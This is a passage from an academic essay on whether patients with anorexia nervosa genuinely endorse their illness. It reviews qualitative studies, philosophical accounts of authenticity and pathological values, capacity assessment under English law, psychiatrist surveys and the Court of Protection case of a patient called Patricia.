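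The exercise required both attitudes, so it cannot show how patients would have weighed them without prompting. But it does show that people who see real benefits in anorexia can be well aware of its drawbacks. A later study of 27 adolescents produced similar letters, but the adolescents valued feeling looked after more and felt more strongly that the disorder had fooled them.

Researchers in Norway interviewed 18 women aged 20 to 34, including 14 outpatients, about what their anorexic behaviour meant to them. Nine described a sense of inner strength or mastery, and eight described feeling more confident or worthy of compliments. Five said the behaviour led other people to care for them, four that it communicated distress they could not put into words, and three that it gave them a new identity.

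People can want nearly all of these things without wanting anorexia. A woman who feels safe only when she follows the rules of her illness may endorse her desire for safety without being attached to the rules themselves. Gregertsen and colleagues therefore suggest that therapists find out what each patient gets from her illness and help her get it in a healthier way. If she gladly accepts the substitute, she probably never endorsed the illness for its own sake. If she turns it down, she may be attached to the illness itself, or she may not believe that the substitute will work.

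In a second Norwegian study, researchers asked 36 women what interfered with their wish to recover. Twenty-seven mentioned benefits of the illness, such as feeling secure or having a purpose. Because the question presupposed a wish to recover, the answers cannot show how many of the women had none.

Serpell's team turned the themes of the letters into a questionnaire, the Pros and Cons of Anorexia Scale, and gave it to 233 women. Those who believed more strongly in the benefits of anorexia had more severe symptoms, including a stronger drive for thinness and more body dissatisfaction. Severity was not linked in this way to how strongly they believed in the costs, so the most severely affected women did not seem to be overlooking the harm. But most of the sample came from a register of volunteers, and the researchers had no diagnostic information for the majority, so the result may not hold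 for patients. The study also cannot show whether valuing the illness makes it worse or a worsening illness makes people value it more.

A different study by Cockell, Geller and Linden (2003) shows why perceived benefits are a poor measure of endorsement. They compared patients who were seriously considering recovery with patients who were not. Those considering recovery listed more costs of anorexia and better understood how they used it to avoid other problems, but the two groups rated its benefits about equally. A high benefit score therefore does not show whether a patient wants to keep the illness or is thinking of giving it up.

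### Wanting an illness without its dangers

*How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* addresses endorsement more directly, because its interviewers asked eight women in treatment to compare the illness with everything else they cared about. All eight saw it as an expression of principles such as discipline and hard work, but seven said it sabotaged other values, especially friendship and family. Seven also wanted to recover, though some of them felt powerless to.

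Several women with anorexia wanted to keep part of the illness. One wanted to keep the confidence it gave her but not to be in danger. Another wished she could either wake up eating normally or stay as she was without the risk of dying. Both were drawn to anorexia without its risks, which does not exist. If a researcher had asked only whether they valued the illness, they would have said yes, but neither was endorsing the illness she actually had.

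Four of the eight women had trouble saying what they valued. One said that a person at a low weight goes into "a kind of blur" and finds it hard to think coherently. She doubted whether patients could use their values as a guide before they had started to recover, and said that her own values changed daily. Testing whether a desire fits a person's values cannot give a clear answer for someone in that state. The study is also small, and most of the women were in therapy, where they may already have learned to discuss their values in this way.

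### Is the illness part of the person?

Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, interviewed girls and women aged 15 to 26 about how anorexia affected their decisions. They argue that anxiety can dominate a patient's beliefs, so that her actual grounds for a decision differ from the reasons she gives. Her anxiety also conflicts with the evidence in front of her, which makes her preferences and beliefs unstable, and this instability leaves her uncertain about who she is. The first point applies even to a patient who sounds sure of herself. If she defends her refusal to eat by citing the value of discipline but actually refuses out of terror, her defence does not show that she endorses that motive.

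Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope identified five positions that people with mental disorders such as anorexia take on authenticity, which Pugh and colleagues summarise:

- The well self is the authentic one, and whatever belongs to the disorder is inauthentic.
- Characteristics that result from taking medication are not authentic.
- The disorder is an authentic part of a single, unified self.
- There are two selves, and both are equally authentic.
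- Authenticity is beside the point, and all that matters is which life would be better.

None of these positions determines whether the person endorses the illness. Someone who considers anorexia an authentic part of herself may still want to be rid of it. Someone who thinks authenticity is irrelevant might choose recovery because it would make her happier, or refuse it because she believes it wouldn't.

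Erler and Hope use these positions to criticise theories like Frankfurt's. Telling a patient that whatever she commits to wholeheartedly will count as hers doesn't help her work out which desires are really hers, because she wants to know before she commits. Pugh and colleagues reply that she can look at how a desire fits with her long-held values, and at whether she can make sense of any changes in the light of those values. By that method, one patient might conclude that her illness is foreign to her and another that it is part of her. The method helps least when a patient has two opposed selves, since each set of values she might use to choose between them belongs to one of them.

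Voswinkel and colleagues interviewed 14 young women in Dutch treatment programmes and found that they viewed their eating disorders very differently. One said, "Without it I don't exist." Another strongly felt that it came from outside and was not who she was. A third saw it as inside her but not part of her identity. This suggests that patients can disown a thought while recognising that it occurs in their own mind.

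Many of the women had also changed their minds. One had gone from thinking "I am my eating disorder" to thinking "I have an eating disorder" as she got better. The researchers found no connection between a woman's view and her weight, the age at which she fell ill or the time since her diagnosis, but with 14 participants they could easily have missed one.

### Learning to treat the illness as separate

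Therapists often encourage this change by talking about anorexia as something separate from the patient, a practice called externalisation. They might ask whether a decision came from her "healthy self" or from the eating disorder, or have her draw the illness as a character. The practice is meant to reduce blame and help the patient and her family work together against the illness.

Cripps, Pugh and Serpell (2024), in *Experiences of externalisation in recovery from Anorexia Nervosa*, interviewed 12 women and one man who all described themselves as in recovery. At first, participants saw no difference between themselves and the anorexia, and thought that the people treating them did not understand. Later they came to recognise that one side of them wanted the comfort and safety of the illness and another wanted a normal life. Ten years on, one woman still asked, "How can I want to do something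 that I don't want to do?" Frankfurt would answer that she has the first-order desire but does not want it to be her will.

Skolnick, Gledhill and Satherley (2026), in *It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me*, heard similar accounts from ten girls and young women aged 15 to 21 who had finished treatment in adolescent services. Rosie (a pseudonym) had at first found her diagnosis rewarding because she took it to mean that she was "doing it right". When her parents tried to treat the illness as separate from her, she insisted that it was who she was. By the interview, she had to ignore anorexic thoughts every day but no longer regarded them as part of her. Ana found it very helpful to separate herself from the illness but also wanted to say "don't take that away from me".

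These women may have realized that they had never really endorsed anorexia, or they may have endorsed it and later stopped. Therapists may also have taught them to describe the past in new terms. Cripps and colleagues see signs that participants had picked up the language of their treatment, and Skolnick and colleagues warn that their participants may have misremembered how they once felt. Rosie's protest to her parents suggests that she at least identified strongly with the illness at the time. It is harder to tell from a memory of an argument whether she had also reflected on it.

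Who suggested the distinction does not matter much to what she endorses now. By Dworkin's standard, a conclusion she reached with a therapist's help is still her own if nobody subverted her reflection. Some of the people Cripps interviewed resisted the suggestion anyway. One interviewee could see two sides to herself but said that anorexia still felt very much like part of her, and she refused to write letters to it.

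Externalisation can also lead those around a patient to dismiss anything she endorses. About half of the women Voswinkel interviewed sometimes felt that relatives or staff treated whatever they said as the eating disorder talking. One remembered her parents attributing everything they disliked to the illness, including things she genuinely wanted. Voswinkel and colleagues suggest that this can be a form of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little credit. A listener who assumes that the illness is speaking cannot learn from the patient's answer whether she endorses it.

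### Could someone endorse anorexia wholeheartedly?

Ambivalence is common in these studies. *In an otherwise limitless world, I was sure of my limit* (Bryant, Aouad and colleagues, 2022) combined 53 qualitative studies covering 1,557 participants. In 24 of the studies, participants described anorexia as a guardian or protector, and in 19 as a role or as intertwined with their identity. Participants described a conflict between feeling in control and feeling out of control in 12 studies, and between wanting to keep the illness and wanting to recover in nine.

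These figures are counts of studies, not patients, so they do not mean that only a small minority of patients were conflicted about recovery. Bryant and colleagues also excluded studies of recovery and treatment, which are the most likely to report that conflict.

How researchers recruit participants affects how many committed endorsers they will find. One study in Gregertsen and colleagues' review used pro-anorexia websites to recruit 14 people who wanted to keep their eating disorder. Users of these websites encourage one another to speak well of the illness, so the participants may have been unusually positive about it. Yet they too were ambivalent. They described anorexia as a tool that gave them control and also as a disease that was taking control away, and one said in a single sentence that they both wanted and did not want to recover. This is stronger evidence of ambivalence than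 the same finding in a clinic would be, because these participants were selected for their commitment to the disorder.

Studies of patients have the opposite bias, because people who don't want to recover are more likely to avoid or leave treatment and so less likely to be recruited. Everyone in the study by Cripps and colleagues was in recovery, and nobody in the study by Skolnick and colleagues was still being treated by an adolescent service. Someone who had endorsed their illness throughout would have been unlikely to be in either study.

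*Perspectives on barriers to treatment engagement of people with eating disorder symptoms* draws on survey responses from people those studies miss, who had symptoms of various eating disorders but had never had treatment. In 11 responses, about a fifth of the total, people gave their attachment to the disorder as a reason for not seeking treatment. One said they did not want to recover, and a 17-year-old said she did not want to lose her eating disorder. These are the plainest refusals in any of the studies. But such answers also expressed fear of gaining weight or losing control, and a short survey answer cannot show whether the person had considered the alternatives.

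Some people may also appear to endorse their disorder because they are exhausted from resisting it. Georgia, one of the young people in the 2026 study, said the anorexic thoughts wore her down until it was "easier to just agree" with them. She resembles the addict who stops fighting his craving after fifteen years, and she might appear content on a questionnaire.

Some people may still endorse their disorder wholeheartedly. *A way of relating to life; myself and others* found that eating disorders become more ego-syntonic over time, until people cannot talk about themselves or their feelings except through the disorder. This was equally true of people with anorexia, bulimia and binge-eating disorder, although some clinicians expect the last two to be more ego-dystonic. The researchers suggest that depression may contribute by making it harder for people to understand their own minds. If so,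 some of this attachment comes from being less able to reflect.

Pugh and colleagues think a person with long-term anorexia could build a coherent character around it and hold its values authentically. To find out whether a particular woman had done so, they would look beyond her feelings at a given moment to her reasons for wanting to stay thin, how those reasons fit with her other long-held values, and whether they have any basis in reality. Someone would also need to ask her more than once, because many patients change their minds, and to ask about the illness as it is, including the harm it has done her and may still do. If she gave the same considered answer each time, Pugh and colleagues could accept her values as her own, whereas Jacinta Tan and colleagues would still attribute them to the disorder.

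## Can a value that a patient endorses belong to the illness?

Tan, a psychiatrist, developed this position in a study published in 2006 with Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and Ray Fitzpatrick. To learn how anorexia affects a patient's competence to refuse treatment, they interviewed ten girls and young women diagnosed with it, aged 13 to 21, and eight sets of parents. The patients also filled in five short questionnaires about their symptoms and took a standard test of decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision for oneself.

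Clinicians use this test, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, to check whether a patient understands the facts about a treatment, appreciates that they apply to her, can reason about the options and can communicate a choice. Patients with anorexia often pass it. In the interviews, however, Tan and her colleagues found that patients had difficulty processing their thoughts and that their values had changed. For some of them, thinness had become supremely important and other parts of life had lost their value. Gadsby's *Anorexia Nervosa, Body Dissatisfaction, and Problematic Beliefs* quotes one patient from the study who valued thinness far above her relationships. When the interviewer asked another why being thin mattered so much, she answered, "It just is, it's all I want."

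A patient like this may know that refusing treatment could kill her and may reason flawlessly from what she values. If anything is wrong, it seems to be the value itself. Tan and her colleagues called such values pathological, meaning that they arise from a mental disorder rather than from the person. They argued that a decision based on a pathological value may not be competent even if the patient passes the standard test.

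Ten interviews can show that some patients think this way, but not how many do or where their values came from. The claim that these values belong to the illness therefore needs a separate argument.

### The argument and its premises

Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, review the debate that followed. With one unstated step filled in, the argument they describe runs as follows:

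1. The patient's extreme valuing of thinness arises from her anorexia.
2. It is likely to fade when the anorexia abates.
3. A value that arises from a disorder and fades with it belongs to the disorder and not to the person.
4. So this value is not the patient's own.

If the argument works, endorsement is not enough to make a preference autonomous, however carefully the patient has reflected. The argument also doesn't depend on harm, so a man who was generous only during manic episodes would have a pathological value even if his generosity harmed nobody.

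Critics have questioned whether the value comes from the disorder. Gough (2025) argues in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* that many patients with anorexia decided to lose weight before they fell ill, so the illness cannot have produced that desire. Nobody compelled them, they had thought about it, and they still stand by the decision.

Defenders could reply that the early desire to be slimmer differs from the later desire to be thin at the cost of one's life. Gough finds this ad hoc. Someone who wants toast and finds there is no bread does not acquire a new desire by going out to buy some. But the reply is stronger when it concerns values. A teenager who wants to lose weight has not yet ranked thinness above survival, and it is this ranking that Tan and her colleagues consider pathological. Defenders could also say that the disorder maintains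 the desire even if it did not create it. Gough has some sympathy with this, but thinks it explains little until someone says what "maintains" means here.

A more awkward problem is that many philosophers of psychiatry regard these values as part of what anorexia is. If they are right, saying that anorexia causes a patient to overvalue thinness is circular, like saying that insomnia causes sleeplessness. To avoid the circularity, defenders of the causal claim would have to show that some other part of the illness, such as starvation or anxiety, changes what patients value.

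Even then, a value's origin would not settle whose value it is, because every value has causes that the person did not choose. Some people blame anorexia on a society that prizes thinness in young women, but Gough points out that people absorb their religion, their idea of a good life and even their favourite toothpaste from society in much the same way. Tracing a value to a mental disorder does not seem to settle the question either. A woman who has been through a severe depression may be more patient with other people for the rest of her life as a result, and few would say that her patience belongs to the depression. Tan and her colleagues can agree, because her patience has outlasted her illness, but their case then depends heavily on the claim that pathological values fade when the illness does.

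### What does it show if a value fades?

Bergamin, Luigjes and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, give the best reason to care whether an endorsement fades. They imagine a patient who arrives in hospital dangerously ill and fully committed to not gaining weight, perhaps even if it kills her. After some treatment she sees more of what she wants for herself and no longer fully endorses that commitment. They conclude that nobody should judge from a single moment whether a motive is authentic, because a person's identity extends over time.

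That a value fades on recovery does not show that it belonged to the illness, because healthy values can also fade when a person falls ill. Patients in Tan's study had stopped caring about other parts of their lives while they were ill. If a woman's love of thinness is not her own because it disappears when she recovers, then by the same reasoning her love of her friends is not her own if it disappeared when she fell ill. Anyone who attributes only the love of thinness to the illness needs a separate reason to think that people are more themselves when they are healthy.

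Defenders can answer that the two values usually have different histories. A woman who falls ill at 25 and recovers at 27 has cared about her friends since childhood, and her friendships are connected to much else in her life, so the illness looks like an interruption. But many patients fall ill in early adolescence, before they have settled adult values to return to. A 35-year-old who has been ill since 13 has spent most of her life with anorexia. Hermann and colleagues note that the argument runs into difficulty when the disorder has become so much a part of someone that she can't imagine being free of it. She may also never recover, in which case the claim that her value would fade is about a life she will not have.

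The argument also depends on what counts as recovery. If doctors don't consider a patient recovered until she has stopped overvaluing thinness, the value fades with recovery by definition. If they judge recovery by her physical health and how she eats, researchers can investigate whether the value fades, but they may find patients who recover and keep it. The argument would not apply to those patients.

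### Is "pathological" a finding or a verdict?

Hermann and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term "pathological value". Tan and her colleagues call a value pathological because of its origin. Others call a value pathological because it is wrong in itself, for instance because the patient gives too much weight to staying thin and too little to nourishment. The second use depends on a judgement about the value's content and so, like other substantive accounts, gives no independent evidence about harm.

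The two uses are easy to confuse. Gough reports a conversation with Hope suggesting that at least some supporters appealed to a disorder as a last resort, because they doubted that anyone could say what was wrong with these states without arguing in a circle. They seem to have been confident that the patients' decisions were impaired before they could explain why. That is a reasonable way to begin an inquiry, but it means the label can't also be evidence that the decisions were impaired. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes a similar complaint about practice, that assessors presume incapacity simply because a patient has anorexia.

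Defenders can avoid this circularity. If a patient's values change abruptly as she becomes intensely anxious and her thinking becomes rigid, and all of this eases together when she is treated, the disorder is the best explanation of the change. A doctor can reach that conclusion without disapproving of thinness. This supports the claim that the disorder caused the value, but it doesn't establish that the value is not hers. The example of the woman whose depression made her more patient gives reason to doubt that inference.

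Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, who drew up the standard criteria for capacity, thought the new category was unnecessary because a starving patient who believes she is fat does not appreciate her condition and so fails the existing test. Such mistakes are common in anorexia. Gadsby describes experiments in which people with anorexia turned their shoulders to pass through gaps that were wide enough to walk straight through, as if their bodies were larger than they were. In another study, many participants were already thinner than the body they picked as their ideal.

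A patient who makes this mistake may be misapplying a value that is fully her own. But Hermann and colleagues object that Grisso and Appelbaum treat values as if they were factual beliefs. Some patients know that they are dangerously thin and don't mind, so an assessor can't point to a false belief about their bodies. Gadsby suggests treating values as a different kind of belief, so that valuing thinness means believing that it is valuable. On that view, these patients could still be mistaken, but an assessor could show this only by knowing what is really worth valuing.

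### Passions and tyrannical coherence

Assessors could avoid judging either the origin or the content of a value by asking, as Pugh does, how well it fits with the patient's other current desires and beliefs. Under this test, wanting to live and also wanting to keep losing weight despite the danger is a problem because the two desires conflict.

But she can also remove the conflict by giving up the wish to live. Some patients say they don't mind dying when they are faced with the danger. If everything else a patient wants now fits with being thin, any remaining wish to live is the desire that fails Pugh's test. Pugh leans towards accepting this result and giving her refusal legal weight. Gough thinks it shows that the test has failed. He calls the problem "tyrannical coherence", since the patient's other desires fit with her desire for thinness only because that desire has reshaped them.

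Gough's description draws on a theory that the philosopher Louis Charland put forward in 2013 with Hope, Stewart and Tan, three of the four researchers who wrote the original study. *Anorexia Nervosa as a Passion* presents the theory as an empirical hypothesis. It takes the concept of a passion from the psychologist Théodule Ribot. A passion in this sense is a long-term emotional condition that centres on a fixed idea and organises a person's life around a goal. Western University, where Charland taught, explains that emotions are simple and brief, whereas a passion lasts for months or years and governs which emotions a person has. A patient with a passion for thinness might feel proud when she refuses a meal and ashamed when she accepts one.

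The theory explains how an ordinary wish to lose weight could come to dominate a patient's life, without supposing that the illness put a foreign value into her. It also explains why she can argue well for what she is doing, since a passion shapes a person's reasoning as well as their feelings. But the theory doesn't show that the value is not hers. Charland and his co-authors regard passions as invaluable when they lead to creative work. A composer who neglects her health and friends to finish an opera has a passion, and most people would say that it is her own. If the only difference is that anorexia is destructive, the theory again relies on harm to identify which values are not the patient's own.

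Gough proposes instead that people are autonomous in a decision only if they can resist the influence of any single desire, emotion or value on it. A desire is tyrannical when it doesn't respond to strong reasons against it and also either drives the person to act or changes their other attitudes to fit it. Sudden urges can be tyrannical too, if they produce an action before the person can reject them. Gough still wants to smoke and expects he always will, but he can easily say no, so he thinks he would be acting autonomously if he lit a cigarette. Similarly, he refuses to eat meat but could eat it if he decided to. By this standard, the composer's passion doesn't threaten her autonomy if she could put the opera aside when her daughter fell ill.

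Gough's account is the most promising attempt to explain what is wrong with the value without condemning it for its content. But it implies that a parent who cannot help running to save a child is not acting autonomously, because the parent's love is irresistible. Gough accepts this and says that autonomy is not the only ingredient of a good life. Yet the parent's love seems to be as much the parent's own as any motive could be. It may be better to say that an irresistible value limits people's control over what they do, and to leave open whether the value is theirs.

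The criterion is also hard to apply, as Gough concedes. Someone who cannot eat and someone who will not eat may behave in the same way. An assessor who treats the refusal itself as proof of inability repeats the earlier circular reasoning. The assessor would need other evidence, such as the patient's failed attempts to do what she herself had decided to do.

### The ability to value

*Competence in health care* notes that most writers on capacity define incompetence as the lack of some ability, whereas the argument about pathological values ties it to a disorder. In *The ability to value*, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) try to bring values into the assessment of capacity while keeping the focus on abilities. They point out that understanding the facts is not enough to decide what to do. A person deciding whether to have a flu vaccination may know all about its risks and benefits, but can't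 choose on the basis of reasons unless something matters to them, such as their own health or their neighbours'.

They divide the ability to value into four parts, each of which can fail:

- **Having values.** A severely depressed patient may not care at all whether she lives or dies.
- **Having access to them.** Terror of needles may drive out everything else that matters to a patient, as it seems to have done to Miss MB.
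- **Reasoning with them.** A patient may agree to an operation and refuse it again several times in two days, depending on his mood.
- **Acting on the result.** An addicted person may decide against taking a drug and then give in to the impulse.

Many patients with anorexia have trouble reasoning with their values or acting on their conclusions. One told researchers that part of her knew she needed help and another part was "screaming at you to run 600 miles in the opposite direction". Another badly wanted to eat some melon that her mother had brought to the hospital, but her hands shook and she couldn't. Harcarik and colleagues would say that the first patient has difficulty with the reasoning and the second with the acting, and they can say this without deciding whether either woman's love of thinness is really hers.

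They add two safeguards. The impairment must be substantial, since everyone sometimes acts against their own better judgement. It must also be due to a dysfunction of the mind or brain. They include this second condition mainly to stop assessors from treating unusual values as a sign of incapacity, and a disorder does not by itself make a value suspect. They illustrate the point with a man who feels that one of his healthy limbs is alien to him and wants a surgeon to amputate it. He has a pathology and an extraordinary wish, but they see no impairment in his ability to value, because he compares a future with the limb to one without it and chooses the one in which he expects less distress.

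This account fits the evidence of ambivalence among patients better than the argument about pathological values does. It offers less help with a patient who is not ambivalent. If she puts thinness first, reasons consistently from it and acts on her conclusion, she has the ability to value. Harcarik and colleagues reject the idea that clinicians should decide which values are correct, so they could not find her incompetent on the basis of her values. Gough would still ask whether she could have resisted. In practice, a patient who has lost a value can also look just like one who has it but cannot access it, and nobody yet knows how reliably different assessors would apply the new criterion.

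The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins proposes a more direct test. As Harcarik and colleagues describe it, an assessor could find a patient incompetent when there is good evidence that the patient is making a serious mistake about her own good and has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. This test covers the unambivalent patient without claiming that her values are not her own, but it requires someone else to judge what is good for her.

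### Making room for the patient's values in treatment

Whatever an assessor concludes about capacity, clinicians must still decide how to respond to a value that their patient defends. Some advocate values-based medicine, which the philosopher and psychiatrist Bill Fulford developed as a partner to evidence-based medicine. Clinicians who follow it find out what a patient cares about and build the treatment around that. Supporters recommend it for anorexia in particular, as a way to avoid paternalism.

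*Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values* (Evans, 2024) argues that it cannot do this. One of Fulford's examples is Diane, an artist with bipolar disorder who asked her psychiatrist for help with hypomania, a milder form of mania. Lithium controlled her symptoms but dulled the emotional force of colours, which she needed for her work, so she stopped taking it. Once her psychiatrist understood why, they agreed that she could stay off lithium if a trusted friend would prompt her to get short-term medication when her mood next began to rise.

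Evans thinks this was never a deep conflict. Diane and her psychiatrist both wanted to reduce her symptoms but differed over how much weight to give her art, so a compromise could serve both aims. Some apparent clashes in anorexia are similar, because a patient may discover in ordinary therapy that she cares more about her health than about being thin. The clash is real when a patient has considered the matter and puts thinness first, because she and her clinician then do not share the aim of treating the illness.

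Evans sees two ways for a clinician to incorporate the patient's values at that point. The clinician might discuss them with her in the hope of changing them. Evans considers this manipulation by someone in a position of power, which brings back the paternalism that the approach was meant to avoid. The clinician might instead discuss them without trying to change them, but would then be taking part in a treatment with some goals that endanger her, which conflicts with the duty of care.

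Supporters might answer the dilemma by arguing that if a therapist explores a patient's values without pushing her, she may eventually see for herself that thinness is incompatible with the life she wants. Evans calls this the Teleological Objection, because it assumes that people naturally move towards health when they get enough therapy. She replies that this is a prediction, and that the evidence on people with severe, long-standing anorexia suggests otherwise. Supporters most need a new approach for these patients, since those with shorter or milder illnesses already tend to do better with standard treatment. Evans finds the same assumption in acceptance and commitment therapy. Therapists who use it help patients clarify their values in order to motivate them to change what they do, but this will motivate a patient to eat only if her values turn out to favour eating.

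Evans is right that nobody can assume the values will disappear. Her claim that trying to change them amounts to manipulation is less convincing. A therapist can say openly that she hopes the patient will change her mind, explain why, and listen to the replies. People often try to change each other's values this way without manipulating anyone. The worry about power is still serious, because patients with anorexia can face coercion even when no court has ordered treatment. If a patient expects to lose privileges or be detained unless she agrees, even an honest argument puts pressure on her.

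### The comparison with a Jehovah's Witness

Evans compares the patient with a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, an example she takes from the philosopher Daniel Groll. Groll argues that overriding such a refusal is especially troubling because the disagreement concerns something central to how the Witness understands himself. Evans thinks the same can be true of anorexia. In both cases, a legally competent adult has a deep and lasting commitment and disagrees with doctors about what is worth living and dying for.

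The argument about pathological values nearly applies to a Jehovah's Witness such as Ms Pindo Mulla as well as to the patient. The Witness may not have chosen the causes of her value, perhaps her upbringing or the people who converted her, and she would probably lose the value if she left her religion. But she has no disorder. So if her value is her own and the patient's is not, something about the disorder beyond its mere presence has to explain the difference.

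Some differences between the two cases could matter. Ms Pindo Mulla had decided to refuse transfusions before the emergency, and losing blood did not cause her belief that they are wrong. A starving patient's devotion to thinness may be partly an effect of starvation, which treatment would relieve, and she may be unable to act on any other value even when she wants to. These are reasons to doubt a particular refusal, and a doctor could look for evidence of each.

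But some patients may show none of these signs. Evans notes that allowing a Jehovah's Witness to refuse blood is different from taking an active part in therapy that serves a dangerous goal. That distinction doesn't help when a patient with anorexia refuses therapy, because her doctor would also only be allowing her refusal. Tarasenko-Struc rejects three explanations of why doctors may routinely force-feed dangerously malnourished patients with anorexia when they may not normally force treatment on competent people for their own good. If a patient has held the same view for years, including when she was well enough to think clearly, and could act otherwise if she chose, her diagnosis does not show that the value belongs to the illness rather than to her.

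## How do clinicians and courts treat an endorsed refusal of treatment?

When a patient refuses treatment because she values thinness above survival, doctors and judges applying English law ask whether she has the capacity to make the decision and, if she doesn't, what would be in her best interests. They seldom have to settle whether the value is truly her own. Standing by a refusal after long thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for capacity.

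### What the tests of capacity examine

*Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* (van Elburg, Danner and colleagues, 2021) traces the four abilities in the MacArthur test (understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice) to American court rulings of the 1980s. A patient who understands her illness knows that it can kill people, and one who appreciates it also recognises that it could kill her. The assessor looks at how she reaches her decision rather than at the decision itself.

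The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, lists similar abilities. People lack capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate their choice. The ability to use or weigh information matters most in anorexia, because many patients can recite the information.

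Neither list includes whether the patient endorses the value behind her choice. But the question still arises when assessors judge appreciation and weighing, because both terms are ambiguous. Van Elburg and her colleagues describe appreciation as the value a patient assigns to her illness or treatment, yet their examples are beliefs, such as "I do have an eating disorder". A patient may believe that she is in danger but not care much. She meets the criterion if appreciation only requires belief, but if it also requires caring about the danger, the assessor is judging her values. Similarly, a patient who gives her survival little weight has still weighed it, while one who is too frightened to consider it has not, and both may simply say no.

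The philosopher Goldberg has proposed also asking whether a decision fits the patient's own story about her illness. This would bring the test close to one of endorsement. Van Elburg and colleagues report Miller Tate's objection that patients with long-standing anorexia would easily pass, which resembles Gough's worry about coherence.

Once someone has found that a patient lacks capacity, the Act requires whoever decides for her to consider her past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she could decide for herself. Her endorsement is then evidence about her best interests, and it can be outweighed.

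### How often do assessors agree?

Elzakkers, Danner and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa*, compared the standard test of capacity with the judgement of experienced psychiatrists. The 70 patients were severely ill women who had had anorexia for almost nine years on average. The psychiatrists thought 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. Yager, Gaudiani and Treem (2022), in *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, report the test results as 43 with full capacity and 25 with diminished capacity, which covers only 68 of the 70 women.

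The totals are close, but whether a particular woman was judged able to decide often depended on which method was used. Nearly half of the women whose capacity the psychiatrists doubted had passed the test, so roughly as many must have failed it while satisfying the psychiatrists. Agreement between the two methods was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

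An earlier paper from the same research, *Mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2016), linked diminished capacity to poorer appreciation of illness and treatment and to a rigid style of thinking. Over two years, women with diminished capacity continued to score lower on appreciation even when they gained weight, which makes it harder to attribute their poorer appreciation to starvation alone.

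Psychiatrists' attitudes suggest that they give little weight to a patient's endorsement of refusing treatment. For *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Doll and colleagues (2008) surveyed senior psychiatrists in the United Kingdom, and about half replied (686). Of those who replied, 72% agreed that patients refuse treatment under the influence of anorexia, so that a refusal does not fully reflect their true wishes or personality, and 90% supported the power to refeed patients compulsorily.

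In the same survey, only 7% of psychiatrists agreed that doctors should refrain from using compulsory powers when patients clearly believe that the advantages of anorexia outweigh the disadvantages, and 85% disagreed. Yet 51% said that, for mental disorders in general, doctors should not use these powers on patients who can make informed decisions, even if the patients are putting themselves at risk. Evidently, many psychiatrists think capacity is a reason to hold back, but hardly any think the same of a patient's belief that her illness is worth having. The replies are two decades old, and most respondents saw few patients with anorexia.

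In a more recent survey, doctors in three countries assessed the same fictional patient, who was refusing treatment. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (Takimoto, 2022) reports that 23% of the 53 doctors in Japan, 32% of the 85 in the UK and 35% of the 85 in the US thought she lacked capacity. The differences between countries could easily be due to chance. Among the UK and US doctors, 77% of those who thought she lacked capacity said it was important to consider values caused by the illness, compared with 57% of the others.

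Takimoto then asked the doctors who had *not* found her incapable whether they would respect her refusal. In the US, 37 of 55 said they would, compared with 30 of 58 in the UK and only 7 of 41 in Japan. So a doctor can accept that a patient is able to decide and still not respect her refusal. Each doctor had only a brief description of the patient, and might have been more or less cautious with a real one.

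The family's wishes also affected what doctors said they would do in a separate survey, *International comparison of physicians' attitudes toward refusal of treatment by patients* (Takimoto, 2022). For an acutely ill patient, 77% of the British doctors chose compulsory treatment if her family asked for treatment, and 63% if her family left the decision to her.

### Patricia's two aims

A woman whom English courts call Patricia developed anorexia at about age ten. She is also autistic and has a profile of pathological demand avoidance, an extreme resistance to being told what to do. By 2023 she had stayed in specialist units 27 times, and staff had restrained her and fed her through a nasal tube six times. That spring her liver began to fail, and the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for adults who lack capacity, had to consider whether doctors could force-feed her again.

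Three doctors told Mr Justice Moor that Patricia should be force-fed. She told him that forced feeding was torture, that she would fight it, and that she could recover only of her own accord. He found reason to believe that she lacked capacity to decide about her treatment. But she had promised to eat more and was doing so, and he thought that force would cause her enormous distress for at best a brief improvement. In May 2023 he declared that forced feeding was not in her best interests. In October he extended the order to all hospital admissions and any medical treatment she did not want, although he recognised that she might well die as a result.

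The court followed the woman's wishes even though it thought she was unable to decide. It treated her wishes as decisive in assessing her best interests, but did not find that she had a right to refuse.

Patricia's health got worse. In January 2025 a specialist unit closed three of its beds so that it could send staff to her in hospital, where they followed a plan she had helped to design. The unit stopped after eight days because she could not keep to the plan. Other units would not admit her, some partly because of the 2023 orders. In March her parents and aunt, who believed that the hospital was about to discharge her to die, asked the court to lift the orders. Patricia strongly opposed their request.

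In July 2025, Mrs Justice Arbuthnot (2025) granted the application in *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia*. Patricia had texted her aunt, "I don't want to die", and wrote that she wanted to travel, swim in the sea and walk up mountains. But she did not want to gain the weight she needed to do any of this. She had told her doctors she wanted to be well enough to live with anorexia, not to be cured of it.

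Both aims seem to have been Patricia's own, at least in the sense that she stated them repeatedly and defended them. Nobody could use the endorsement test to choose between them without knowing which she put first. Ms Pindo Mulla had put her faith above her life, but Patricia did not accept that she had to choose. She pointed out that she had been this ill for a long time and had not died, and she insisted that she could improve if everyone left her in control.

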